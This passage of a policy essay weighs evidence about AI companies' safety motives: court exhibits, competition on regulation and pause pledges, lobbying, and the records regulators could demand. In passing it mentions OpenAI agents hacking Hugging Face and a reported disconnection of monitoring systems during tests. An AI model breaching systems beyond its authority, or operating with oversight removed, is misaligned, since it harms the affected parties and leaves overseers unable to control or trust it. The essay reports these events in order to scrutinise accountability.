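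If Altman or Musk is often dishonest, we should give less weight to everything he says, including his warnings, reassurances and accounts of his own motives. We would then have to rely more on what he does, but his dishonesty wouldn't favour any particular explanation.

The verdict doesn't help much either. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The dispute was about a charity's mission and who controlled it, so the lawyers had little reason to look for safety budgets or instructions to lobbyists.

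Lawyers also choose the documents that help their side. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 1 in 10,000 of an honest executive's messages looks damning out of context, and 3 in 10,000 of a dishonest executive's do. If lawyers search 50,000 messages from each, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one damning message from the honest executive and will almost certainly find one from the dishonest one. Finding one is therefore almost no evidence of dishonesty. The total would be more informative, since we would expect about 5 from the honest executive and 15 from the dishonest one, but the public sees only the messages that someone chose to exhibit.

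A document is more trustworthy if its author wrote it before any dispute and had something to lose by writing it, and if the whole exchange is available. The 2016 email largely meets these standards, although OpenAI chose when to publish it. Emails from 2026 may be less trustworthy, because executives who have seen their rivals' messages read out in court will be more careful in writing.

### Companies in the same race

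If competition forces companies to act as they do, companies facing the same competition should act alike, but they have often taken different positions on regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, while CCIA, which represents Google and Meta, opposed it. xAI took no public position. OpenAI and Anthropic then disagreed over the stricter Massachusetts proposal. Each company evidently had some choice despite the competition.

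The companies have acted much more alike on promises to pause than on bills. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises, though their leaders disagree widely about the danger. This is roughly what the race explanation predicts. Pausing alone might give a rival the lead, while endorsing a bill doesn't, so competition should make companies act alike on pauses but let them differ on bills.

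Legal risk is another possible reason. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone the following month. A company's lawyers might well advise it to remove a promise that the law had made enforceable, even if its leaders weren't worried about rivals. But SB 53 can't fully explain these changes, because OpenAI added its clause about rivals' behaviour in April 2025, before the law passed.

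It's tempting to go further and say that because Anthropic supported a bill and OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic's leaders must care more about safety. But companies with identical motives can still behave differently. Imagine five companies that want only customers. Suppose 30% of customers prefer a careful supplier, and the other 70% prefer one that puts fewer restrictions on its models:

- If no company has a careful image, the five share the market equally and get 20% each.
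- If one company builds a careful image, it gets 30%, and the other four get 17.5% each.
- If a second company copies it, the two careful companies get 15% each, so the second would have done better to stay as it was.

Commercial motives alone could produce one careful-looking company and four ordinary ones, even if none of them cared about safety. Anthropic may be sincere, but standing out doesn't prove it. To rule out the commercial explanation, we would need to see Anthropic support a measure that lost it more business than its careful image gained.

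The companies differ in other ways that affect their politics. Google has a search business and a large lobbying operation that long predate its AI models. Shareholders can't easily dismiss Zuckerberg, whereas Altman once lost his job for five days. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, so its staff probably agreed about risk from the start. With only five companies that differ in so many ways, we can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

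Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems, because its founders and legal structure mostly stay the same. In 2025 OpenAI wanted federal law to override state rules, but by the autumn of 2026 it was supporting state bills. In between, its models became much more capable, its agents hacked Hugging Face, and it started preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these could have caused the change.

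The most informative test would compare a company's positions on two rules that differ in one respect. If a company opposed a rule that applied only to American developers but supported the same rule once it also covered Chinese developers, fear of Chinese rivals would be the obvious reason. If it opposed both, we could mostly rule that reason out. Legislators could run this test by asking companies in writing, before a vote, which changes would win their support.

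### What is missing, and who could supply it

Instructions to lobbyists would be the most valuable evidence. They would show what a company asked for in private, which compromises it would accept, and whether its chief executive knew. OpenAI could publish the instructions behind its August 2026 letters to Massachusetts legislators, and Anthropic could do the same for its draft federal bill. Legislators and their staff, who have less reason to protect the companies, could also describe what lobbyists said in meetings.

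Safety budgets would test the prediction about unseen spending, and the most useful figure would be the monthly share of computing power that goes to safety research. A share that fell whenever competition intensified would support the race explanation. If the share had always been small, even when the company was comfortably ahead, the reputation explanation would look more likely. Outside evaluators could report these figures if their agreements allowed it, and companies preparing to sell stock could include them in the prospectus.

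Trade associations know how their members voted on letters opposing state bills, or at least which members objected. CCIA could publish this information, and Google or Meta could disclose its own votes. If Google had voted against the Massachusetts letter, we would have to reconsider whether the letter reflects the position of Google, Hassabis's employer. A Google investor could ask about the vote at a shareholders' meeting, though the company would not have to answer fully.

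Prosecutors and courts can demand records that companies won't release voluntarily. On 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face breach, in a letter released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including any concerns, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing models. Records in that category could show whether employees had asked for better protection and who turned them down. That would be the best available test of the divided-company explanation at OpenAI.

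The letter only asks OpenAI to keep the records, so the public may never see them, and it doesn't cover lobbying. But its signatories warned that OpenAI could face sanctions for destroying evidence if a lawsuit followed, and demanded that the company not punish employees who report unlawful or harmful activities. They also cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. If that is right, the records should show who disconnected the systems and whether it was to save time.

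Florida has gone further and sued OpenAI for breaking consumer protection law. In the complaint, the Attorney General's department says it knows about OpenAI's public statements directly and makes its other allegations on "information and belief". Nearly everyone outside these companies also has direct knowledge only of what the companies say publicly. If the case proceeds far enough, the state will be able to demand internal documents and question executives under oath.

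People can misjudge their own motives even under oath. When Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit that "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", he may well have believed it, and a leader whose beliefs have shifted to suit his interests could sincerely swear that he puts safety first. Questions about events are harder to get wrong. Someone could ask Altman whether he read the Massachusetts letters before OpenAI sent them, Hassabis whether he ever objected to Google's lobbying, and Amodei whether he opened the draft bill before it leaked. Emails and file records could then confirm or contradict their answers.
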